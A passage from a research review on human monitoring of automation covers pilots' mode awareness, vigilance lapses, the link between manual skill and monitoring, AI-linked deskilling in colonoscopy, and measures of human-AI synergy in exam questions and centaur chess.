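There is some reason to doubt the "no difference" result, because the researchers told the pilots to answer whether or not the events applied to the aircraft they currently flew. A pilot with 8,000 hours on one type may know its automation very well but be unable to explain another's. The study is therefore a better test of whether experience builds a general understanding of flight automation than an understanding of a particular aircraft. The simulator experiment is more relevant to the latter, and in it experience helped with some things but not others.

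Both studies also lacked the most useful comparison group, people who knew the automation well but could not fly. The results show that flying skill is not enough for supervising an autopilot, but because every participant was a trained pilot, they cannot show whether it is necessary. The radio-beam event suggests that it sometimes helps.

### Where pilots look

A questionnaire can show what pilots know when they have time to think, but not whether they would have noticed the problem in flight. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk he gave while working on human factors at Boeing, Mumaw (2000) asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots look in the wrong places or because they don't know what to expect from the system. He and his colleagues, including Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens, tracked pilots' eyes to try to find out.

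The researchers recruited 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, half of them captains, from two US airlines. Each pilot flew a simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device recorded where they looked. Afterwards, the researchers tested the pilots' mental models of the automation.

During the cruise, the researchers got the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT. Its label looks much like the one for VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the planned path and starts the descent at the right point. VNAV ALT instead holds the aircraft's altitude past that point. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) report in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that only four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode in time. Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT label during the cruise but did nothing about it. The other seven either never looked at it or had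 missing eye-tracking data for that period.

On three occasions, the researchers also made the display show the wrong mode for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. Pilots looked at the false label 31 times in total and remarked on it once.

Often they did not look at all. The researchers checked whether pilots looked at the mode display within 20 seconds of a real mode change, and found that they often had not:

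- 34% of the time when the pilot had selected the new mode,
- 31% when the automation changed mode by itself and the change was to be expected, and
- 40% when it changed mode by itself and the change was less expected.

A separate experiment with six crews flying a Boeing 737 simulator between Amsterdam and London produced a similar figure. Mumaw and colleagues report that the crews failed to look at 40% of mode changes within 20 seconds. The crews were supposed to check each change on the display and then call it out, but they made only 146 callouts for 521 changes, and in 114 of those callouts the pilot spoke before looking. A pilot who does this is reporting what they expected the automation to do, which is of little use to the other pilot if that expectation is wrong.

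### Could it all be inattention?

These results are consistent with a simpler explanation, that people are bad at watching machines. On this view, pilots miss mode changes for the same reason lifeguards miss swimmers, and the quality of the pilots' mental models matters little.

*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) provides the best evidence on this question. The researchers asked 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, to act as the monitoring pilot in a simulator while someone else flew. One of the monitoring pilot's routine duties is to call out when the aircraft is approaching or leaving an assigned altitude. This requires no knowledge of hidden modes, only reading the altitude and speaking at the right time.

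The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made every callout. They knew an experimenter was sitting behind them, which if anything should have made them more careful.

In laboratory studies, people who watch a display for a long time get worse at spotting things, often within 15 minutes. Casner and Schooler found no such decline during flights of about that length. The pilots seldom watched without a break, because they had other jobs to do, such as talking to air traffic control. But they missed more callouts when they were busy with other jobs, making 42% of those that came due, compared with 82% when they were only monitoring.

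When nothing interrupted the pilots, the experimenter asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time it had nothing to do with the flight. The effect of this mind-wandering on their callouts depended on the phase of flight. On the arrival, where altitudes follow one another with hardly a pause, pilots made 68% of the callouts that came just before they reported an unrelated thought and 91% of those that came before a thought about the flight. On the approach, which has natural breaks between altitudes, they made 92% of the callouts before an unrelated thought and 70% of those before a thought about the flight. The pilots seem to have saved much of their daydreaming for moments when there was nothing to call out.

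The pilot's role also mattered. With the automation fully engaged, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring both mostly watch it, but the participants' thoughts were elsewhere 21% of the time when they were flying in this way and 41% of the time when they were monitoring.

In UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, a news article about the study, Casner calls watching a computer at work "a job for a robot, not a human being." The results were a little better than that suggests, since pilots who weren't busy with something else caught more than four in five callouts. Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 misses to another task, a wandering mind or both, and the other 12 remain unexplained. Some of those 23 links must be coincidental, because the experimenter asked about thoughts up to two minutes before or after a callout, and pilots reported unrelated thoughts more than a third of the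 time anyway.

Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that faulty mental models don't explain every missed mode change. If pilots with more than 17,000 hours miss a quarter of the callouts in a task that needs no special understanding, they will miss some mode changes even when they understand the modes perfectly. Sarter and Woods saw something similar in their experiment. When they cut off the glideslope signal during the final descent, the glideslope indication and the guidance bars vanished from the display in front of the pilot. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the display.

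But inattention cannot explain all the results either. Most of the pilots who filled in Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire could not explain why the aircraft did not respond to the new runway, even though nobody was distracting them. Sarter and Woods asked about the aborted takeoff before the aircraft had moved. In both cases, the pilots lacked the necessary knowledge even after the researchers had directed their attention to the problem.

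As the Asiana crash showed, attention also depends on understanding. Mumaw and colleagues review a model by Wickens in which four things draw a pilot's eyes to an instrument: how conspicuous it is, how often it changes, how little effort it takes to look at it, and how much it matters to the task. Only the last comes from the pilot, who must understand the situation to judge what matters. The 747-400 pilots missed unexpected mode changes more often than expected ones (40% against 31%), which fits this, although the difference is not large.

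### What an eye tracker can decide

The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing may have failed to understand the label, or they may not have registered it. Mumaw, who helped run the experiment, and Billman caution in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that looking at a display doesn't prove a pilot has taken in what it shows. A person's eyes can rest on a display while they listen to the radio or think about something else. In a well-known experiment, almost half of the people watching a video for one kind of action failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Similarly, a pilot who expects to see VNAV PTH may look at VNAV ALT and miss the last three letters.

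The nine pilots may have misread the label, or read it correctly without knowing what it meant. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open, but they report that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. This suggests that at least some of them had a gap in their knowledge.

The false labels are even harder to interpret. Mumaw and colleagues point out that the pilots may have looked without noticing, or may have noticed but not known enough about the modes to see that the label was wrong. A pilot who noticed the odd label might also have seen no reason to mention it, because the researchers had changed only the display and the aircraft went on flying normally.

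Eye tracking gives stronger evidence when a pilot doesn't look at something than when they do. Someone who never looks at a label almost certainly hasn't read it, although a pilot can notice larger changes, such as moving numbers on the altitude scale, out of the corner of an eye. The recording doesn't show why the pilot looked elsewhere. Mumaw and colleagues also question whether eye trackers are precise enough to distinguish a look at one small label from a look at the instrument next to it.

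Mumaw and Billman prefer to judge pilots by what they do. A pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent has very probably seen the label, understood it and worked out what would happen. If the pilot does nothing, any of those steps could have failed, so researchers also need to ask what the pilot noticed and test what the pilot knows. The 747-400 experiment did some of this, so it was more informative than eye tracking alone would have been.

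Eye-tracking studies also suggest that a habit useful for flying by hand may be a poor one for supervising the autopilot. Mumaw and colleagues describe one study in which 20 pilots flew an approach by hand, and the four who flew it best spent more time than the others looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose and wings are level. In another, ten pilots used the autopilot to fly an approach they should have abandoned. The five who wrongly continued spent more time looking at the attitude indicator, and less at the navigation display, than the five who gave up the landing. But the groups were tiny, and the two studies used different aircraft and tasks. A third study, of 17 crews, found that pilots do generally adapt. When the autopilot was engaged, the pilot flying looked much less at the attitude indicator and more than twice as much at the navigation display.

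A direct test would measure how well the same pilots fly by hand and how well they monitor, then check whether the two are correlated. Casner and Schooler tested 16 pilots on monitoring and also had them fly eight segments that tested their manual flying, but they published the manual flying results in a separate paper, and their monitoring paper does not compare the two. Sixteen pilots would probably have been too few to show anything but a very strong correlation.

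## Does being able to do the task make someone a better monitor?

Being able to do the task seems to make someone a better monitor, at least if they learned it on the system they later watch. The best evidence is a small laboratory experiment from the late 1970s, in which people who had first steered a cursor by hand were better at noticing faults when an autopilot steered it. A related worry is that people lose such skills when automation takes away their practice. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from people doing the task without the machine rather than monitoring it.

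### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that supervising a task depends on being able to do it comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and to take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

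Taking over manual control requires skill that monitoring does not maintain. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and it settles quickly, while inexperienced operators overcorrect and make it swing around the target. Without practice, people lose their sense of when to adjust and by how much, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. If the process starts to swing, that person will also struggle to tell whether the problem is in the plant or in their own control. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

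Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge thought that people come to understand a process only by using their knowledge and seeing the results, and that they would forget what they learned in a classroom if they didn't practice it. Operators in manual control also have a mental picture of what the plant is currently doing. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to build up that picture. A supervisor who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

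The first supervisors of automated plants had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of supervisors would not have. If she was right, an automated system's early safety record makes it look safer than it will be once the former manual operators retire.

Most of this concerns taking over, and Bainbridge's claim about monitoring is more modest. In a complex process, where variables may have to follow a particular path over time, the monitor must know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes "special training or special displays". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) credits her with the stronger view that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or for. But her wording leaves open the possibility that a good display could be enough for someone who had never run the plant.

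Bainbridge also raised a problem that skill does not solve. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. She called this an impossible task.

### Steering first, then watching

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment, but Kessel and Wickens had already tested part of its argument in *The Internal Model*. Their participants were 18 male students, who watched a target move along a partly predictable path on a small screen. A cursor had to be kept on the target while random disturbances pushed it about. The student steered the cursor with a joystick in the manual condition and watched a simple autopilot steer it in the automatic condition.

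In both conditions, the student also had to notice when the cursor began to respond differently to steering. Normally, pushing the stick mostly set the cursor's speed, but after a "failure" it mostly set the acceleration, so the cursor was slow to start and stop. The computer introduced failures only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor would sometimes have jumped visibly. When students noticed a change, they pulled a trigger to restore normal steering. If they did nothing for six seconds, the computer began to restore it anyway. Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four to six failures.

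The students formed three groups of six and took part on six consecutive days:

| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered | Watched |
| 2 | Watched | Steered |
| 3 | Watched | Watched |

Each three-day block had one day of training, then two days of testing with 15 trials a day. In ten of the 15, the student also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the left hand.

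Counting detections alone would not have been a fair measure, because a student who kept pulling the trigger would have caught every failure. Kessel and Wickens therefore combined the rates of correct detections and false alarms into one accuracy figure, the area under what psychologists call a ROC curve. It is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1.0 for perfect detection. People can also become more accurate by waiting longer before they respond, so the final score took account of speed:

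score = 10*A* − *t*

where *A* is the accuracy figure and *t* is the average response time in seconds. Someone who guessed and took five seconds would score 0, and someone who detected every failure instantly would score 10. A student with an accuracy of 0.9 and a response time of three seconds would score 6, the same as one with an accuracy of 0.8 who took two seconds. Kessel and Wickens admit that this exchange rate is somewhat arbitrary. They based it on how much more the response times varied than the accuracy figures.

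In the first three days, the students who steered detected failures faster and more accurately than those who watched. The second three days showed what carried over:

- **From steering to watching.** Group 1, who had steered first, scored higher as watchers than students who were watching for the first time and had never steered. Group 3 had spent just as long in the laboratory but scored no higher in their second block than beginners did, so mere familiarity with the set-up probably doesn't explain Group 1's advantage.
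- **From watching to steering.** On their first day of testing at the joystick, Group 2 detected failures much better than Group 1 had on theirs. By the second day the advantage had gone, and over the two days together it was not statistically reliable.

Steering first helped people monitor the autopilot, but they did not do as well as people who were steering at the time. In the second block, Group 2, who were steering with the joystick, did better than Group 1, who were watching the autopilot.

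The evidence for the benefit to watchers is weak. It comes from 12 students on trials without the second cursor, and the result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance (*F* = 5.19, with 4.96 needed). Kessel and Wickens also compared Group 1 with beginners, and used Group 3's lack of progress to rule out familiarity as the explanation. Comparing Groups 1 and 3 directly in the second block would have been a better test.

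Their earlier experiment fits poorly with the result. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977), five student pilots switched between steering and watching. If steering improves watching, these five should have been better watchers than the later students who only watched, but Kessel and Wickens report that watchers performed almost identically in the two experiments. They suggest that switching had hurt the steering, because the students relied on what they could see and neglected what they could feel. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why the watching was no better. The two experiments used different people, so the mismatch doesn't refute the later result, but it is a reason to want a replication with more than six people in a group.

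### What carried over

Kessel and Wickens think the students who steered had built a better mental model of how the cursor responded to the stick, and used it when they watched. Someone steering can move the stick and see what happens, while someone watching can't easily tell whether the autopilot or a random disturbance moved the cursor.

On this account, practice helped because it taught the students about one particular system. They learned to steer the same cursor that they later monitored, and practised detecting the same failure. The experiment therefore supports the combination of hands-on practice and system-specific understanding, but does not show which of them helped. Separating the two would have required a group who learned to steer a cursor that responded differently. If that group had monitored no better than beginners, general steering skill would not have explained the benefit.

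The experiment also resembles some kinds of supervision more than others. The failures were in the cursor, while the autopilot followed one fixed rule throughout. A pilot whose aircraft is slowly icing up while the autopilot flies is in a similar position, and knowing how the aircraft normally feels could well help. Many experienced pilots could not explain unexpected mode changes, but this knowledge would help less there because nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

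The reason people at the joystick did better than watchers is less clear. Wickens and Kessel had suggested that people at the joystick could feel the change through their hands, which began to adjust to it. Gawron's review *Is Something Wrong?* (2019), published by the US research organisation MITRE, describes a follow-up in which Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that resisted the hand with one that moved freely. They expected people using the free-moving stick to detect fewer failures, but the type of stick made no difference. The abstract of the journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), adds that monitors with and without manual experience rely on different cues.

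### When the person in control notices less

Other early experiments found that monitors did better than people in control. Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, studied pilots making simulated landings in poor visibility. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its vertical movement, both or neither. Pilots detected a failure significantly faster in a direction the autopilot was controlling than in one they were flying themselves. According to Gawron, the 15 professional pilots missed failures only in directions they were flying by hand.

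Gawron writes that the pilots' workload rose sharply as more of the flight was automated. Ephrath and Curry report the opposite in their own abstract, where workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored. Their account fits the detection results better, since a pilot who is busy steering has less attention left for failures. But workload was probably not the only cause, because they separated its effect from that of being in control and found that being in control mattered most.

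Laurence Young had earlier found the reverse. In Wickens and Kessel's description of his experiment, watchers took two to five times as long as people in control to notice that a system had begun to respond differently. But his task was simpler than Ephrath's, with movement in only one direction. Young's watchers also saw a display controlled by another person, who adapted to the change and so partly hid it. Ephrath's autopilot did not adapt, so the deviation stayed visible.

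Gawron quotes William Rouse, an engineer who reviewed these studies in 1981 and offered a sensible way to reconcile them. He argued that being in control helps if it gives the person direct clues to the failure and leaves them enough attention to use them, and that otherwise it just adds work. Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, describes a model by Curry and Ephrath that similarly predicts monitors will be faster when steering takes a lot of attention or when the person in control is slow to adapt.

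A recent experiment suggests that both effects still occur. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) asked 20 professional pilots to fly a simulated twin-propeller aircraft by hand and on autopilot. Without any warning sounding, an engine gradually lost power in some flights and ice slowly built up in others.

| Problem | Average time to notice, by hand | Average time to notice, on autopilot |
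|---|---|---|
| Engine losing power | 20.8 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Ice building up | 69.8 seconds | 77.7 seconds |

The difference for ice narrowly missed significance (*p* = .058). On autopilot, eight pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two seem to have corrected for the ice without realising it. With the engine failure, 13 pilots noticed the falling pressure on an engine gauge when on autopilot, compared with seven when flying by hand, perhaps because autopilot gave them more time to look at the gauges.

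The pilots could benefit from the feel of the aircraft even while the autopilot was flying. The simulator's control column moved with the autopilot, and pilots who kept their hands on it noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than those who did not. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so some of this difference may be because more alert pilots tended to keep them on the column.

None of these experiments shows that people can monitor a task well without knowing how to do it. They compare someone who is steering with someone who is watching, and the pilots in Ephrath and Curry's and van den Eijkel's experiments could all fly already. Only the transfer experiment varied what the watchers had learned beforehand.

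Gawron also mentions a study that seems to compare pilots with people who may never have flown. Parasuraman and colleagues had people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system handled the engines. Participants noticed 70% of engine faults when they ran the engines themselves and fewer than 40% when they only monitored. For pilots, Gawron says only that the rate was below 60%. This means they missed more than 40% of the faults, but the figure is too vague to show whether their training or experience helped.

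### Does automation wear the skill away?

If doing a task helps with monitoring it, a supervisor who no longer does the task may slowly get worse at monitoring as well as at taking over. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the manual flying of the same 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who missed a quarter of their altitude callouts. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, although only two of them ever practised with all the automated aids switched off. When they flew the arrival by hand without those aids, they strayed too far from their assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

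The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with flying. When Casner and colleagues took away the flight management system and asked them to navigate with radio beacons, only one of the 16 completed the flight without a significant error. Four did not begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. All 16 had learned to navigate this way early in their careers, but none had practised it recently.

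Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings for faulty instruments and introduced three faults. This tested monitoring as well as flying, since the pilots had to notice each fault, work out what was wrong and keep flying safely.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
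| Heading indicator off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many failed to check other instruments or prevent the consequences. Half set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

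The experiment does not show that automation caused any of this, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had kept navigating by hand. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more did make more navigation errors (*r* = .56) and set off more stall warnings (*r* = .76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots maintain their thinking skills by following what the automation is doing, which would mean that good monitoring preserves the ability to do the task. But people whose minds wander may simply do worse at anything that needs concentration.

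An experiment summarised by Gawron gives some support to the idea that staying involved preserves skill. Kerstholt and Passenier gave each of 30 students of seafaring one of two aids for diagnosing faults on a ship. One aid made the diagnosis by itself, and the other needed the student to enter readings from the affected systems. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the aids, the students who had entered readings approached problems more methodically. This last part measured how well they did the task unaided, not how well they monitored the aid.

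The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

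Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Several other things changed over the same months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial detection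 rates, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that chance could explain some of this. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

The results from the days with AI also raise doubts. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no more than they had found without AI a few months earlier, even though AI of this kind raises the detection rate in randomised trials. Either the doctors had become worse at looking even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would explain at least part of the fall without any loss of skill.

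Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for what happened within three months to doctors with an average of nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view of AI's long-term effects. It is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, and its subtitle calls the study's result "a reassuring signal".

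The Polish figures that fell measured how well the doctors did the task itself, searching without AI. When the AI is on, they still search for themselves, but they also have to decide which of its marks to believe and remember that it can miss things. Those extra duties resemble supervision, and Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well the doctors performed them.

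## Has working with AI been measured as an ability separate from doing the task?

Researchers have measured the ability to work with AI at least twice, once in people answering exam questions with a chatbot's help and once in chess players using engines. In both studies, the people who did best alone were not reliably the ones who did best with a machine. But both mainly measured the quality of the joint result, and a person can get good results from an AI system without being good at catching its mistakes.

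### One equation, two abilities

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed a public dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned chatbot, and earned ten cents for every correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o, which got 71% of the questions right by itself, or Llama-3.1-8B, which got 39%. People working alone got 55.5%. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

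A percentage score would be a poor measure of each person, because everyone answered only a few questions and some people got harder ones than others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a statistical method common in exam design. It treats each answer as a contest between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from everybody's answers at once:

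chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(*difficulty* − *ability*))

Here exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

The usual version gives each person one ability. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two:

| Condition | Ability of person *i* | Difficulty of question *j* |
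|---|---|---|
| Alone | *θᵢ* | *βⱼ* |
| With AI | *κᵢ* | *βⱼ* + *γⱼ* |

The term *γⱼ* lets a question be harder or easier when people have AI. Suppose two people, both with *θ* = 0, answer a question with *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0. Alone, each has a 27% chance of getting it right. If one has *κ* = 1 and the other has *κ* = 2, their chances with AI are 50% and 73%. A model with one ability per person would have to predict the same result for both.

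*κ* covers everything that affects the joint result, including the person's knowledge of physics, how they word the prompt, whether they accept the reply, and what the chatbot contributes. A high *κ* therefore doesn't by itself mean that someone is skilled at working with AI. The interesting question is how much *κ* varies among people with the same *θ*.

### How separate are they?

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether the second ability improved their model by comparing how well the versions with and without it would predict unseen answers. The version with two abilities did better by 50.9 on their measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 10.2, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

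Riedl and Weidmann estimate that solo ability and ability with AI correlate at 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. On that estimate, solo ability accounts for only about 12% of the differences in how well people do with AI. But three questions are too few to measure one person's ability precisely. The typical uncertainty in a person's solo ability (0.91) was larger than the spread between people (0.85), so they make no claims about individuals.

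Among the participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). This is probably the better figure, and at that level solo ability accounts for about 41% of the differences in ability with AI. These participants answered their six questions in two sets of three, so Riedl and Weidmann could also estimate the correlation between solo ability in one set and solo ability in the other. It was 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98), although both sets were meant to measure the same thing. Working with AI does look different from working alone, but much less different than a correlation of 0.34 would indicate.

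In a further analysis, people who were better at answering the questions alone also did better with AI, but a unit of solo ability made about half as much difference with AI as without it (0.46 against 1.00). GPT-4o raised the average chance of a correct answer by an estimated 24 percentage points, and Llama by 16. Riedl and Weidmann had estimated those gains at 29 and 23 points in the 2025 version of the paper, so the results depend a good deal on the analysis. People who did badly alone gained the most, partly because the best had little room to improve.

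### Working out what the chatbot needs to know

Riedl and Weidmann think that people who do unusually well with AI are good at theory of mind, which is reasoning about what someone else knows, believes and intends. They had a language model score each person's messages to the chatbot from 0 to 5 for signs of it. Messages scored higher if, for instance, the user mentioned being a beginner in physics or asked whether the chatbot could be wrong, and lower if the user asked it to answer a question without saying what the question was.

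People with higher scores did better with AI, but their scores had no reliable link to how well they did alone. The estimated effect on solo work was positive, at 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99, so a real benefit is quite possible. Riedl and Weidmann make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they write that such people are "no better at solving problems when working alone". The additional effect with AI was 0.65, with an interval that only just excludes zero (0.02 to 1.26). A narrower score, which ignored friendly touches such as "hello" and "thanks", gave a clearer additional effect of 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57).

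The scores are based on people's messages, which they typed only while working with AI, so the scores come from the same part of the session as the results they predict best. Someone who was bored by then might have written lazy prompts and answered carelessly, which would link the scores to results with AI but not to results from working alone.

Riedl and Weidmann partly address this by rating the quality of the chatbot's replies. People whose messages on *other* questions showed more theory of mind got better replies, while solo ability made no difference. People also got better replies on questions where they showed more theory of mind than they usually did. This fits Riedl and Weidmann's explanation, but a clear prompt may get a good reply even if its writer was not thinking about what the chatbot knew. They accept that they cannot establish the cause.

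It is also unclear whether this skill depends much on understanding a particular system. Each participant used only one chatbot, so the data can't show whether the people who did well with GPT-4o would have done well with Llama. A general social skill should carry over between systems, but knowledge of one system's quirks might not. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) found signs of a general skill. People led groups of AI agents and groups of humans, and success at one correlated with success at the other at 0.81. Good leaders of both asked more questions and engaged in more conversational turn-taking. If Riedl and Weidmann measured something similar, it is closer to good communication than to a pilot's knowledge of what the autothrottle does at 40 knots.

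### The same players with and without an engine

Chess has a much better measure of solo ability than three exam questions, because tournament players have ratings that reflect years of results. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. All of them had entered tournaments in which people used chess engines, the programs that analyse positions and choose moves. The researchers compared three formats:

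| Format | Who chooses the moves | Games in the main analysis | Share drawn | What a higher ordinary rating did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The player | 4,929 | 39% | More wins, fewer losses |
| Centaur | The player, who can consult an engine at any time | 905 | 54% | No more wins, very slightly fewer losses |
| Engine | An engine that the player has selected and tuned | 122 | 77% | No detectable effect |

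In conventional chess, a rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. That advantage almost disappeared in "centaur" games, where players could use a chess engine. Engines prevent most blunders, and clear mistakes were only about a sixth as common in centaur games as in conventional ones. Having a stronger engine than the opponent also made no detectable difference, probably because anyone could download a top engine free or for about $60.

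The players still affected the results, though. Krakowski and colleagues also rated each player on earlier results in centaur tournaments and, separately, in engine tournaments. Players with better centaur records went on to win more centaur games, and players with better engine records lost fewer engine games. Past winners can be expected to keep winning, so the researchers also counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. The researchers suggest that good players chose engines that would surprise their opponents, tuned them to exploit the other engine's weaknesses and built better databases for them. But they could not find a single account of exactly how people add value in engine chess.

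This new capability was unrelated to ordinary playing strength in centaur chess (*p* = .34). In engine chess the relationship was negative, but this result is based on 84 games and could plausibly be chance (*p* = .063). The analysis compares each player with the same player at other times, rather than strong players with weak ones, so it shows only that when someone's ordinary rating went up, their centaur or engine rating did not go up with it.

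The evidence on that comparison is less direct. Stronger players did not win more centaur games, as the table shows. Of the 12 tournament winners whose backgrounds the researchers traced, ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six had an official chess rating. Those six averaged 1,994, just below the 2,000 the US Chess Federation requires for the title of "expert".

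### Could the choice of players explain it?

Krakowski and colleagues checked whether the best chess players had stayed away from centaur tournaments, which could have made ordinary strength look less useful than it was. In 2005, the first year of such tournaments, the average rating was 2,462 in centaur games and 2,487 in conventional ones. The averages diverged only later, apparently because strong players left once their strength no longer helped them. The results also held when the analysis covered only 2005 to 2008.

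Similar average ratings don't rule out a subtler kind of selection. A grandmaster might enter a centaur tournament out of curiosity, but a weak player has little reason to enter unless they are good with computers. Chess strength and computer skill would then tend to be negatively related among entrants, even if they were unrelated among chess players in general. The best-known centaur result is from a 2005 tournament, which two American amateurs won ahead of grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill at "coaching" their computers. Their win could reflect a separation between the two skills among chess players in general, or only the selection of who entered.

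### When the engines got stronger

These skills may also not stay useful for long. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that a human contribution can help at one stage of the technology and become useless or harmful at another.

In correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines, some world championship finalists may still be better than others at working with an engine, but the results seem largely to have stopped showing it. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, and every finished game was a draw (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament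 Commissioner*).

Edwards's earlier games suggest that chess knowledge still mattered. In one, the engines of the time favoured castling, which led to an endgame where White was a pawn up. Edwards knew that Black could draw this endgame by setting up a blockade, so he played a different move and reached an endgame he could win, further ahead than the engines could calculate. To do this, he had to understand the position and know that engines overrated an extra pawn in positions like it.

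*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes simulated teams that paired a strong engine with a program that imitates human moves. An expert could identify only a small part of each partner's advantages over the other, and more chess expertise soon stopped helping.

### Insiders, outsiders and the same AI

Knowing the work seems to matter more when the AI still falls short of a specialist than it did in chess, where the engine was far better than the person using it. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at IG, a British trading company. Employees outlined and then wrote an article for the company's website, which was normally the job of its web analysts. According to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, 12 analysts took part, along with 26 marketing specialists, whose work is fairly similar. A third group came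 from more distant jobs. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI tool built for the company.

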